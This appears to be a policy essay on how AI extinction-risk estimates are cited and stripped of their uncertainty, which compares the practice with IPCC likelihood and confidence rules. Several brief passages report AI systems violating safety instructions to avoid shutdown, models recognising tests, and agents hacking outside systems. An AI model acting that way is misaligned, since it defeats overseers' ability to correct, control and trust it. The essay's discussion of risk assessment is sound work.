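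The comparison is a good reminder that people can tell frightening stories about harmless machines, but it is weak as an estimate. Physicists could check the fear that a particle collider would create a dangerous black hole against nature, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. There is no comparable natural test for superintelligent AI.

Omaar's paper doesn't rest on the comparison, though. It defines existential harm as the annihilation of humanity or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. This is far clearer than the question Schumer asked, and is the most precise event definition on record from the forum. Omaar, a sceptic, declined to attach a probability to it. She accepts that lawmakers can't know which group of experts is right, and proposes an institute to test whether anyone has built AGI and to prepare a response.

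Other opponents object to the whole subject. Krietzberg quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, as saying that "there's no science in X risk" and that government should deal with the concrete harms already happening. The Gladstone authors conceded part of this, writing that there was no direct empirical evidence either that a future AGI would behave dangerously or that it would behave safely. That lack of evidence is as good a reason to distrust an estimate of zero as it is to distrust their 20%.

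Reuters reports that President Trump said on 10 September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. It would be wrong to list him at 0% on that basis, since a person can be unconcerned about a risk of 1% or may not have thought about the number at all.

The British government opposed a ban on superintelligence but, at least in its later statements, did not play down the danger. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. In September, Narayan called for stronger defences, according to the headline of *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026). *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reports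 that in December he suggested that the possibility of extinction worried him. People with the same p(doom) can disagree about whether a ban would work, so a vote against one is poor evidence of a low estimate.

### Did any figure change a decision?

It is fairly easy to show that a politician cited an estimate, but showing that the estimate changed a decision requires knowing that the decision came afterwards, that the decision-maker relied on the figure, and that they would have acted differently without it.

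Hubinger's post could not have prompted the Sanders–Casar bill, because the sponsors had already announced it. Jones wrote his letter within a day or so of the post and cited Hubinger's comments, so the post very likely prompted the letter, or at least its timing. It is less clear whether the letter influenced Burnham. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that the prime minister told a Commons committee on 30 November that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. This was close to what Jones had asked for, but it came nearly twelve weeks later. Lynch reports that Burnham told MPs he had been warned that AI could advance beyond human control, but by then many sources had given such warnings.

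The Gladstone report had even less visible effect. According to TIME, a State Department bureau had wanted the report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, but the department didn't respond when asked what it had decided. Greg Allen, a policy expert at a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the central recommendation, a legal limit on training. In September 2026 JB Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen complained in Common Dreams that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI regulation and no agency able to investigate serious AI incidents. The report may have influenced officials out of public view, but the government had not set up the licensing system it proposed.

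The best evidence that estimates affected a lawmaker suggests that they made him less alarmed. After the 2023 forum, Schumer told reporters that some participants were less worried about catastrophic risks than he had expected. He had just heard their estimates, some of which were zero. But he had also listened to two hours of discussion, so the estimates alone can't explain his impression. He also concluded that alignment research matters, which almost any estimate above zero would support.

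The effect of a percentage is even harder to isolate in September 2026. Reuters links the lawmakers' alarm to the two researchers' warnings, to AI agents hacking outside systems, and to safety researchers leaving their companies. Some members of Congress had already been worried for months. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion in April that "took a turn toward the existential" as each member aired their anxieties. The warning that gave no number also had an effect, as Parliament invited Coxon to give evidence (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*).

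Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra were due to address senators on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes the event as private, bipartisan and an hour long, though Common Dreams called it a hearing. A hearing would normally produce a transcript in which anyone could check the figures and the conditions attached to them, whereas after a private briefing the public depends on attendees to repeat them, as it did with Schumer's question in 2023.

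## Why the uncertainty gets lost

People who report back to colleagues after a private briefing usually repeat the expert's conclusion and leave out most of the reasons. Researchers who study organisations, science and the news have described several ways uncertainty gets lost like this. Most of their work is about other subjects, such as missiles and muscle disease, and hardly anyone has measured these effects for estimates of AI risk.

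### Conclusions without their evidence

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon described *uncertainty absorption*, which happens when people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion. For example, a sales department might read hundreds of letters from customers and tell the factory to expect 4,000 orders. The factory manager can't see that the letters supported a forecast of 2,500 nearly as well. The manager can judge only whether the sales department is usually right, which gives that department a good deal of influence over the factory.

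March and Simon offered this as a theory and did not measure how much uncertainty each level of an organisation removes. The process is often useful, since no minister could read everything that every official has read, but people who receive only a conclusion can't update it. Suppose Maria Lind reached 10% by multiplying three estimates, one of which was a 50% chance that capable enough AI would exist in time. If new models make that practically certain, her estimate doubles to about 20%, but a minister who was told only "10%" can't tell that the news affects it.

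The sign of uncertainty absorption is that someone can repeat a figure but can't say what would change it. Gladstone AI's range of 4% to 20% may be an example, because many people who read it in the press would not have known that only five to ten people had given estimates.

### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that the people who know a technology best may trust it less than people slightly further from the work. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, had written a 1990 book, *Inventing Accuracy*, about the guidance of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement went into them. Supporters of the missile programme who used the figures, but had not produced them, were surer of them. Outsiders, such as critics of the programme and supporters of rival weapons, were the least sure. On a graph of uncertainty against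 distance from the work, the middle group is at the bottom of a dip, or trough.

The graph is a sketch based on interviews and documents, with no measured points. Myanna Lahsen's 2005 study of climate modelling also complicates it. Lahsen found that the producers of the models were often hard to separate from the users, and weren't always the best judges of a model's accuracy.

If the trough exists for AI risk, researchers should hedge their estimates while the advisers, campaigners and reporters who quote them sound sure. Geoffrey Hinton's "gut feelings" became a plain 20% in a web page's summary, which looks like an example, although summaries have to leave something out and the writer may have been no surer than Hinton. A proper test would compare how far researchers and the people who quote them think another month of study could move the figure. No one appears to have done this. It's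 also unclear who counts as a producer, because someone who trains AI models knows a lot about training but may have taken an estimate of extinction from somebody else.

### Repeated citation

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how researchers came to believe that patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, have abnormal amounts of β amyloid, or the molecules it comes from, in their muscle fibres. β amyloid is the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. By October 2007, 242 papers, linked by 675 citations, had discussed the claim.

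Four of the most influential papers contained data supporting the claim, but all four came from one laboratory and had serious technical weaknesses. Another six papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, together covered 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones.

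The claim then gained support without much new evidence. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. The number of distinct chains of supportive citations increased 777-fold to 220,553. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data; other authors ignored it. About 95% of all the chains passed through four review articles by one research group, and the reviews contained no original data on the claim.

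Some of the wording also became firmer as authors repeated it. One paper had proposed that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it when stating as fact that they come before other damage. Of the 37 citations supporting statements about this timing, nine were to papers that did not address it. Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found biased or invented citations in eight, which some applicants used to justify their proposed research. The agency had released only nine of the 27 proposals requested, so eight in nine is not a reliable rate. Greenberg did not test whether the claim itself was true.

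Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes how supporters of an operation on lung tumours cited one another heavily, while a paper questioning it received two citations. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* discusses a network of claims about how often physicians die by suicide, in which the researchers couldn't identify any single primary source.

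Outright failures are less common, but the risk of one grows with each link in a chain of citations. *MyCites* quotes an analysis of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all. If each link in a chain of five had that chance of failing, independently of the others, the chain would contain at least one failure about 31% of the time (1 − 0.928^5).

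Nobody seems to have mapped the citation network for an estimate of AI risk. Such a map could show whether several citations lead back to one source, or to a source that doesn't contain the claim. Hinton and Elon Musk each said they agreed with the other's 10–20%, which is a very short citation loop. Hinton's range would be a good subject for a full map because his early statements are known and there are hundreds of later ones to compare with them.

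### Press releases and caveats

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) studied where exaggeration in health news begins. It compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the original papers. A press release or story counted as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper, for example by saying that wine causes a disease when the paper reported only a correlation.

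| Type of claim | Press releases that exaggerated | News exaggerated when the release did | News exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans inferred from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

So most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, which scientists normally approve. Exaggerated releases didn't clearly attract more coverage. The study is observational, and unusual wording in a paper could have misled the press office and the journalist separately, but journalists do rely heavily on press releases.

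A second study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), looked at caveats, which press officers often fear will put journalists off. It added 534 releases from major journals, for a total of 996. For claims about causes, 63% of releases with a caveat got news coverage, compared with 47% of those without. For advice, the figures were 48% with a caveat and 56% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a release had a caveat about causes, 46% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with 10% when the release had none.

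Only an experiment can show whether the caveats themselves made any difference. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine offices to different suggested edits, some of which included a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Of the releases assigned to get that statement, 53% received coverage, compared with 56% of the rest. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.8 to 1.0, so a small loss of coverage is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

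The trial was less clear about whether journalists repeat caveats. About 15% of news stories had a caveat when the researchers had intended the press release to include one, and 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Press offices rejected 45 of the 111 statements the researchers suggested, and had already put similar ones in many other releases, so the groups differed less than planned. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by what they actually contained, 20% of stories had a caveat if the release did and almost none if it didn't. Releases with caveats also got news coverage more often, 66% of the time against 52%. But this comparison doesn't use the random assignment, so both results are only correlations.

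Press offices may also have changed their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that causal overstatements became less common after the first study, though the timing doesn't prove that the study caused the decline.

The findings on press releases apply better to surveys than to the errors of September 2026. Survey organisers write a summary that reporters copy, whereas Evan Hubinger posted his estimate himself, so press releases can't explain those errors. IFLScience repeated a sentence about "a greater than 10% chance" that was already wrong in the researchers' own paper, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first described a predicted share of votes as a probability. When a news story matches the organisers' summary but not the survey question, that is a sign that the error began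 in the summary.

### Which figures people choose to repeat

People may also repeat round, memorable or extreme figures more often than other figures, which could mislead the public even if every quotation were accurate. If 90 of 100 researchers put the risk at 1% and the other ten put it at 50%, their mean estimate is 5.9%. But if reporters are nine times as likely to quote someone who says 50%, half of the published figures will be 50%, and the published mean will be 25.5%. This bias would show up as a gap between the quoted estimates and a full survey of the same group, but not in a check of each quotation against its source.

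The percentages that circulate also come only from people who choose to give one. Stuart Russell rejected Chuck Schumer's request for a p(doom), and Hodan Omaar gave only a comparison, so neither provided a percentage that others could quote in a news story or add to a list.

The idea that the press favors the most alarming AI estimates is still conjecture, and the known examples point in different directions. Scientific American notes that the headlines about the 2023 AI Impacts survey were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Reporters looking for the most alarming number could have used the 10% median for loss of control, or its 19.4% mean. The New York Times essay of March 2023, however, seems to have used the question with the higher median. A fairly easy test would be to count how often the press has quoted each person on a public list of p(doom) values, but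 fame would distort the counts, since the press would quote Hinton whatever figure he gave.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty deliberately, for fear of looking incompetent. Some feel that spelling out their uncertainty would suggest more precision than they have, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. But the article argues that leaving it out forces decision-makers to guess how strong the evidence is, and they may guess wrong.

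van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested the fear about trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field test on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some people read only that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other groups read about tigers in India or global temperature. The sentence clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in its source. The range had no significant effect on either.

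For the field test, 1,531 readers of a live BBC article in October 2019 answered a short survey. Each reader saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. The word "estimated" had no significant effect on any of these measures, including how certain the figure seemed. Readers chose whether to take part, so they may not have been typical.

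Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures in 12 countries. They then ran a British study in which half the participants saw a forecast of average daily deaths for the coming week and half saw the current figure. The table shows how much stating the uncertainty changed trust in the number, on a seven-point scale.

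| Study | People | Figure | With a range | With a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | 1,122 | Unemployment, tigers or temperature | −0.21, not significant | −1.01 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, BBC test | 1,531 | Unemployment rate | Not significant | Not tested |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | 10,519 | Share of older COVID-19 patients needing hospital care | −0.15 | −0.26 |
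| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | 2,309 | Current or forecast deaths | +0.11, not significant | −0.36 |

Across these studies, giving a range reduces trust in the number little or not at all and has no clear effect on trust in the source. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, they found that a range caused a small loss of trust in the numbers, while stating the uncertainty in a sentence caused a loss more than three times as large. However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people shown a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally.

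Trust can also change later, when a figure turns out to be wrong. According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Batteux and colleagues found in an experiment that people lost trust in a government representative after learning that vaccines worked less well than they had heard. They lost less trust if the first message had included uncertainty.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to p(doom). One reason for optimism is that even a very wide range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number. In their third online experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told participants that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. That nearly 13-fold spread is close to the 15-fold spread between the 2% and 30% that Lind might reach after further study. Giving the range without the central figure did reduce trust, which may matter for an estimate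 like Hinton's 10–20%.

But all of these figures were measurements or came from models fitted to data. The most important thing to know about an AI estimate is usually how weak its basis is, and van der Bles and colleagues didn't test information about the quality of the evidence. The closest thing they tested was the sentence, which did lower trust in the number. A researcher who says "this is a guess" should probably expect the same. But people ought to trust a number less if it is a guess, and the researcher needs to protect their trust in the speaker, which fell much less in these experiments.

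There also appears to be no published experiment on how readers interpret a stated percentage chance of extinction from AI. The comparison with aircraft safety in Axios is a plausible account of how the public hears 10%, but it is a journalist's impression. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the audience's own estimates, not how they interpreted someone else's. A useful experiment would show people Hubinger's figure with and without its time horizon and its author, then ask what they think will happen, by when, and how many experts agree.

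### When the lost detail doesn't matter

A legislator might reply that this is normal and harmless, because a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance call for the same action. In 2023, Malo Bourgon made a similar point about the Senate forum's question.

Sometimes the exact probability of catastrophe doesn't matter to a policy decision. Suppose a law would halve the risk. It would remove one percentage point if the risk is 2%, and ten if the risk is 20%. A legislator who thinks a reduction of half a point is enough to justify the law should vote for it either way. This may well be the case for measures that impose little burden, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. But if only a reduction of five points or more would justify the law, the legislator should support it at 20% and oppose it at 2%. That is more likely with a more burdensome measure, such as a permanent ban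 on superintelligence, which would also give up whatever benefits the technology might bring.

An estimate's conditions and time horizon can get lost, as well as the size of the risk. Lind's 2% is conditional on governments restricting AI, and a legislator who hears the figure without that condition might decide that restrictions are unnecessary. The time horizon can matter too, because a research programme that needs 15 years is a reasonable response to a danger spread over a century but a poor one to a danger in the next five years.

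Legislators don't have to rely on a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends additional tools for handling uncertainty when there is so little evidence. Legislators who do rely on one probability can test whether a missing detail matters by asking if any plausible version of it would change their vote, but only if somebody has told them it is missing. The answer also holds only for that vote, and colleagues may later use the same figure without the detail to argue for a much more expensive law.

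## How the IPCC states likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has rules meant to keep such details attached to its findings. Its chapters run to thousands of pages, but most policymakers see only a short summary. Authors therefore have to state briefly how probable a finding is and how good the evidence for it is, and explain their reasons in the chapter so that readers can check them.

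The IPCC's first guidance on stating uncertainty dates from 2000. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* gives much of the credit to the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who co-wrote the guidance. But in the fourth assessment, published in 2007, the IPCC's three working groups still stated uncertainty differently. According to IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the group on physical science mostly stated likelihood, while the group on climate impacts mixed likelihood with confidence. The same term can also mean different things in different disciplines and languages, as IPCC (2010) noted after a meeting on the subject in California.

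The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in the same year and found that some authors had assigned high confidence to vague statements with little evidence. At the time, "high confidence" officially meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so these authors had in effect given untestable claims a probability of about 80%. The council recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale "to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes". Estimates of the probability of AI "doom" do the same thing when the speaker doesn't define the word.

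Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) rewrote the rules in the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The IPCC kept them for its Sixth Assessment, completed in 2023. The IPCC says its seventh cycle formally began in July 2023. It appears not to have published a replacement for the 2010 note yet.

### From evidence to a confidence level

An author team first rates the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type (theory, measurements, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. The team also rates the degree of agreement as "low", "medium" or "high".

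These two ratings determine what the team may say next. The table sets out the rules for the nine possible combinations.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
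| Low agreement | Only the two ratings | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

A team that can't give a confidence level or a probability reports its ratings of evidence and agreement instead, such as "limited evidence, low agreement". Three combinations of these ratings have no explicit rule, so teams use their judgement. A chart in the note shows confidence rising with both evidence and agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that some combinations may not support any confidence level.

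The IPCC uses five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Since 2010 the levels have had no percentages attached, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%. Authors are supposed to report "low" and "very low" confidence only on matters of major concern, with an explanation.

The note also advises the team on how to reach its judgement. Groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and people stick too closely to earlier estimates. One remedy is for each author to write down an assessment before the discussion starts. Most p(doom) figures in circulation, including Hinton's and Musk's, lack this protection.

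Experts also tend to underestimate the chance that their whole understanding of a system is wrong. A forecaster who estimates the risk of a disaster by multiplying three probabilities can carefully consider the uncertainty in each and still overlook another way the disaster could happen.

### The likelihood scale

A team can state a likelihood only if it has some basis for a probability, which may be statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. The terms have these meanings:

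| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

Most of the ranges overlap. An outcome with a probability of 0.5% is exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely all at once. On this scale "likely" sets only a minimum of about 66%, whereas in ordinary speech it suggests that the speaker would not go as far as "very likely". The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so 65% could still count as likely. A team that knows more than the word conveys should preferably give a numerical range or the full probability distribution instead.

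When the IPCC gives a likelihood for an event without mentioning confidence, readers can assume the authors have high or very high confidence in that likelihood. If their confidence is lower, the authors have to say so. There is no such convention for p(doom).

A team that knows very little should report its ratings of evidence and agreement, rather than use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". The note also warns that wording can change how people react to the same probability. For example, a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so the note suggests stating both.

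### From a chapter to the summary

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment found that people probably warmed the planet's surface by between 0.8 °C and 1.3 °C from the late nineteenth century (1850–1900) to 2010–2019. The third chapter of its 2021 report on physical science based this range on a comparison of several studies that had separated human from natural influences on temperature. Each study had its own range for human-caused warming, with a calculated 90% probability that the true value fell inside it.

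The IPCC authors took the narrowest range, to the nearest tenth of a degree, that covered all of the studies' ranges. The studies' figures would have allowed them to call this range "very likely", but they called it only "likely" because the studies might have underestimated natural variability or the flaws that climate models share. They used their judgement to lower a calculated probability and recorded their reasons.

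The summary for policymakers gives the same likely range, with a best estimate of 1.07 °C and a reference to the chapter, but leaves out the reason for choosing "likely". March and Simon called this kind of omission "uncertainty absorption". Here, a reader can find the missing reason by following the reference to the chapter, which contains what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a "traceable account". Hardly any p(doom) figure has one, so tracing Hinton's took transcripts, broadcasts and a good deal of guesswork.

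The same summary says without any qualifier that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The rules allow this where the evidence is overwhelming.

### Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes

The Sixth Assessment's closest parallel to AI catastrophe is its treatment of events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The IPCC calls these *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes* and defines them as outcomes whose consequences could be very large and whose probability is low or, despite the name, not well known. The name would be awkward for AI catastrophe, since some researchers put its probability above 50%.

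For example, the IPCC projects with medium confidence that if greenhouse gas emissions are very high, sea level in 2100 will likely be between 0.63 and 1.01 metres above the 1995–2014 average. Since "likely" can mean a probability as low as 66%, the chance of the actual rise falling outside that range could be as high as about one in three.

A planner designing a flood barrier to last a century needs to know how far above the likely range the sea could rise. The summary therefore adds that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" under the same emissions, and labels this "low confidence". The uncertainty comes mainly from the ice sheets. Tall ice cliffs at the edge of Antarctica might collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them, but scientists disagree about whether and how fast this would happen.

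The higher projections draw partly on a formal survey of ice-sheet experts, so like estimates of AI risk, they rely on expert judgement. The IPCC included that judgement even though it is subjective, but kept it separate from the better-supported projections. The summary's graph shows the more extreme case as a dashed line, and the caption says that the line is not part of the likely range.

The sea-level example is a good precedent for describing an extreme outcome and saying how weak the evidence is, but not for printing "10%, low confidence" in an AI assessment. The 2 metres is the size of the rise, not its probability, and the summary gives no likelihood term for a rise that large. An engineer can use the size alone to check whether a barrier would survive it. With human extinction, the size of the loss is already clear, and people are arguing about the probability.

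The summary also states, with medium confidence, that the Atlantic's main system of currents will not abruptly collapse before 2100. On the scale the IPCC used in 2007, "medium confidence" meant about a 5 in 10 chance of being correct. A reader still using that scale would conclude that the currents have about a 50% chance of collapsing by then. In this summary, however, the phrase means that the evidence against a collapse this century is moderately good.

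### How readers and authors use the words

Few readers look up the scale, and it doesn't help them much when they do. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the 2007 assessment and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table, and others saw the numerical range printed next to each likelihood term. People's answers were generally too close to 50%, even when they had the table. Printing the range in the sentence brought their answers closer to what the IPCC meant.

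Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the comparison with about 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, because the results of one American experiment could have reflected the English language or US climate politics. Participants read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Most took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean around 70%. The pattern was much the same in every country. Adding the range again improved people's answers, made the four terms easier to tell apart, and reduced the differences between languages.

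Answers that are too close to 50% overstate the probability of an unlikely event, so readers who see that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" may think it more probable than the writer does. The effect could differ for a catastrophe, because Mastrandrea and colleagues point to evidence that people interpret such words differently depending on how bad the outcome is. Neither experiment used sentences about AI. Both tested only likelihood terms, so they don't show how readers interpret "limited evidence, low agreement".

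The remedy is to print the range beside the term, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)", which takes up hardly any more space. Even so, the Sixth Assessment's summary for policymakers explains its terms in a footnote, which is close to the arrangement that worked less well.

Authors have trouble with the system as well. The InterAcademy Council's complaint and the working groups' differing practices both concerned the fourth assessment. The 2010 note fixed part of the problem by separating confidence from probability, but it left other choices open. Under the note, a team should have high or very high confidence before assigning a likelihood to an event, but the paragraph on ranges has no such condition. The sea-level authors could therefore write "likely" and "medium confidence" about the same range, which readers can understand only by keeping both scales in mind.

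The rules are also easier to apply to temperatures than to politics. The preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* is about the difficulty of applying them to the effects of climate policies. The rules are even harder to apply to AI catastrophe, because it depends on the behaviour of companies and governments and on a technology that does not yet exist.

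### What an author team could write about AI catastrophe

Suppose an author team following the 2010 rules had to assess whether AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050.

The evidence includes theoretical arguments, laboratory experiments and surveys of experts, but no past cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a similar mix of evidence for risks from future AI capabilities, and wrote in February that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. By July, AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which adds that cases of agents violating instructions are accumulating.

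Such experiments test whether AI systems sometimes resist control, which is one step towards a catastrophe. They provide much less evidence about whether a system could go on to kill hundreds of millions of people. There are also fewer independent sources of evidence than publications, because the companies that build the models design many of the safety tests. "Limited" is the fairest rating for the evidence on the catastrophe as a whole.

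Agreement is low. For example, the AI experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were still far apart after months of discussion.

Limited evidence and low agreement is the one combination for which the rules allow neither a confidence level nor a likelihood term. The team could write:

*A catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 cannot be ruled out (limited evidence, low agreement). It would depend mainly on how capable AI becomes, whether people find reliable ways to control it, and how well societies could contain a failure.*

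The rules explicitly accept surveys of experts as a basis for a probability, and the team could use the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts of almost the same event. But under the note, the team should have high or very high confidence in a likelihood it assigns to an event, and a survey can show what experts think without giving anyone high confidence that they are right. Surveying ten times as many people would make the median more precise but would add no evidence about whether AI can be controlled.

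Choosing a term would also mean choosing between the groups. The 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction is "exceptionally unlikely", while a figure above 50%, such as David Krueger's, is "more likely than not". A term that included every serious estimate would have to cover nearly the whole scale. The team would therefore probably leave out the likelihood term, and could report the survey results separately as a description of opinion.

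The phrase "cannot be ruled out" is still weak because it is true of almost anything, including an alien invasion. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against findings so general that they lose their meaning. For outcomes that nobody can measure, they ask authors to explain the governing factors and the key indicators to watch. In this case, that explanation would have to provide most of the information.

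The team could say more about individual steps. The rules require separate judgements for a cause and for an effect that depends on it. The ratings below are one plausible set, and a real team might well disagree.

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | What the team could state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI models can tell when people are testing them | Medium | High | A confidence level |
| Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking | Medium | High | A confidence level |
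| AI will match or surpass people at cognitive tasks by 2030 | Medium | Low | No explicit rule, so probably the two ratings |
| AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 | Limited | Low | Only the two ratings |

The first two findings could reach "high confidence". A careless summary might then state that scientists have high confidence that AI is dangerous, and a reader would probably apply that rating to the last row. To prevent this, a summary has to keep each rating in the same sentence as its finding.

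### What does not carry over from climate science

The IPCC's rules depend on a large literature. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 publications, many based on measurements that anyone can repeat. With so much material, "robust evidence" and "high agreement" are realistic ratings for many findings. In a small field where people read and cite one another, high agreement might only mean that everyone relied on the same few arguments.

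The IPCC can also work slowly, publishing a comprehensive climate assessment every five to seven years. An AI assessment on that schedule would describe systems no longer in use. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, and theirs was the second edition in just over a year. A faster schedule leaves less time for review, and each confidence level would need a date.

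The third difference is that governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors have to confirm that any changes still match the chapters. Approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary later, because its own delegates accepted the wording, but it also lets governments weaken that wording. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. An AI body could adopt the evidence ratings without line-by-line approval, though governments would then find its reports easier to ignore.

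### The two international AI assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains no scale for likelihood or confidence in the pages that explain its scope and methods. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full control of the text.

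Ordinary words for probability are harder to interpret without a scale. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In an IPCC report, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but here it could mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. They also describe four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. They call all four "plausible" and don't say which are more probable.

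The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that policymakers must prepare for loss of control, a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also says that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely. In ordinary prose, this is close to the IPCC's "limited evidence, low agreement". Each chapter on a risk also has a section on gaps in the evidence, which partly serves as what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

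The writers do use numbers where they think the basis is good enough. They quote a survey forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, and an estimate that AI training becomes about three times as efficient each year, with a range of two to six times. They don't appear to object to forecasts in general, but they give numbers for electricity use and not for loss of control, which is consistent with the IPCC's rules.

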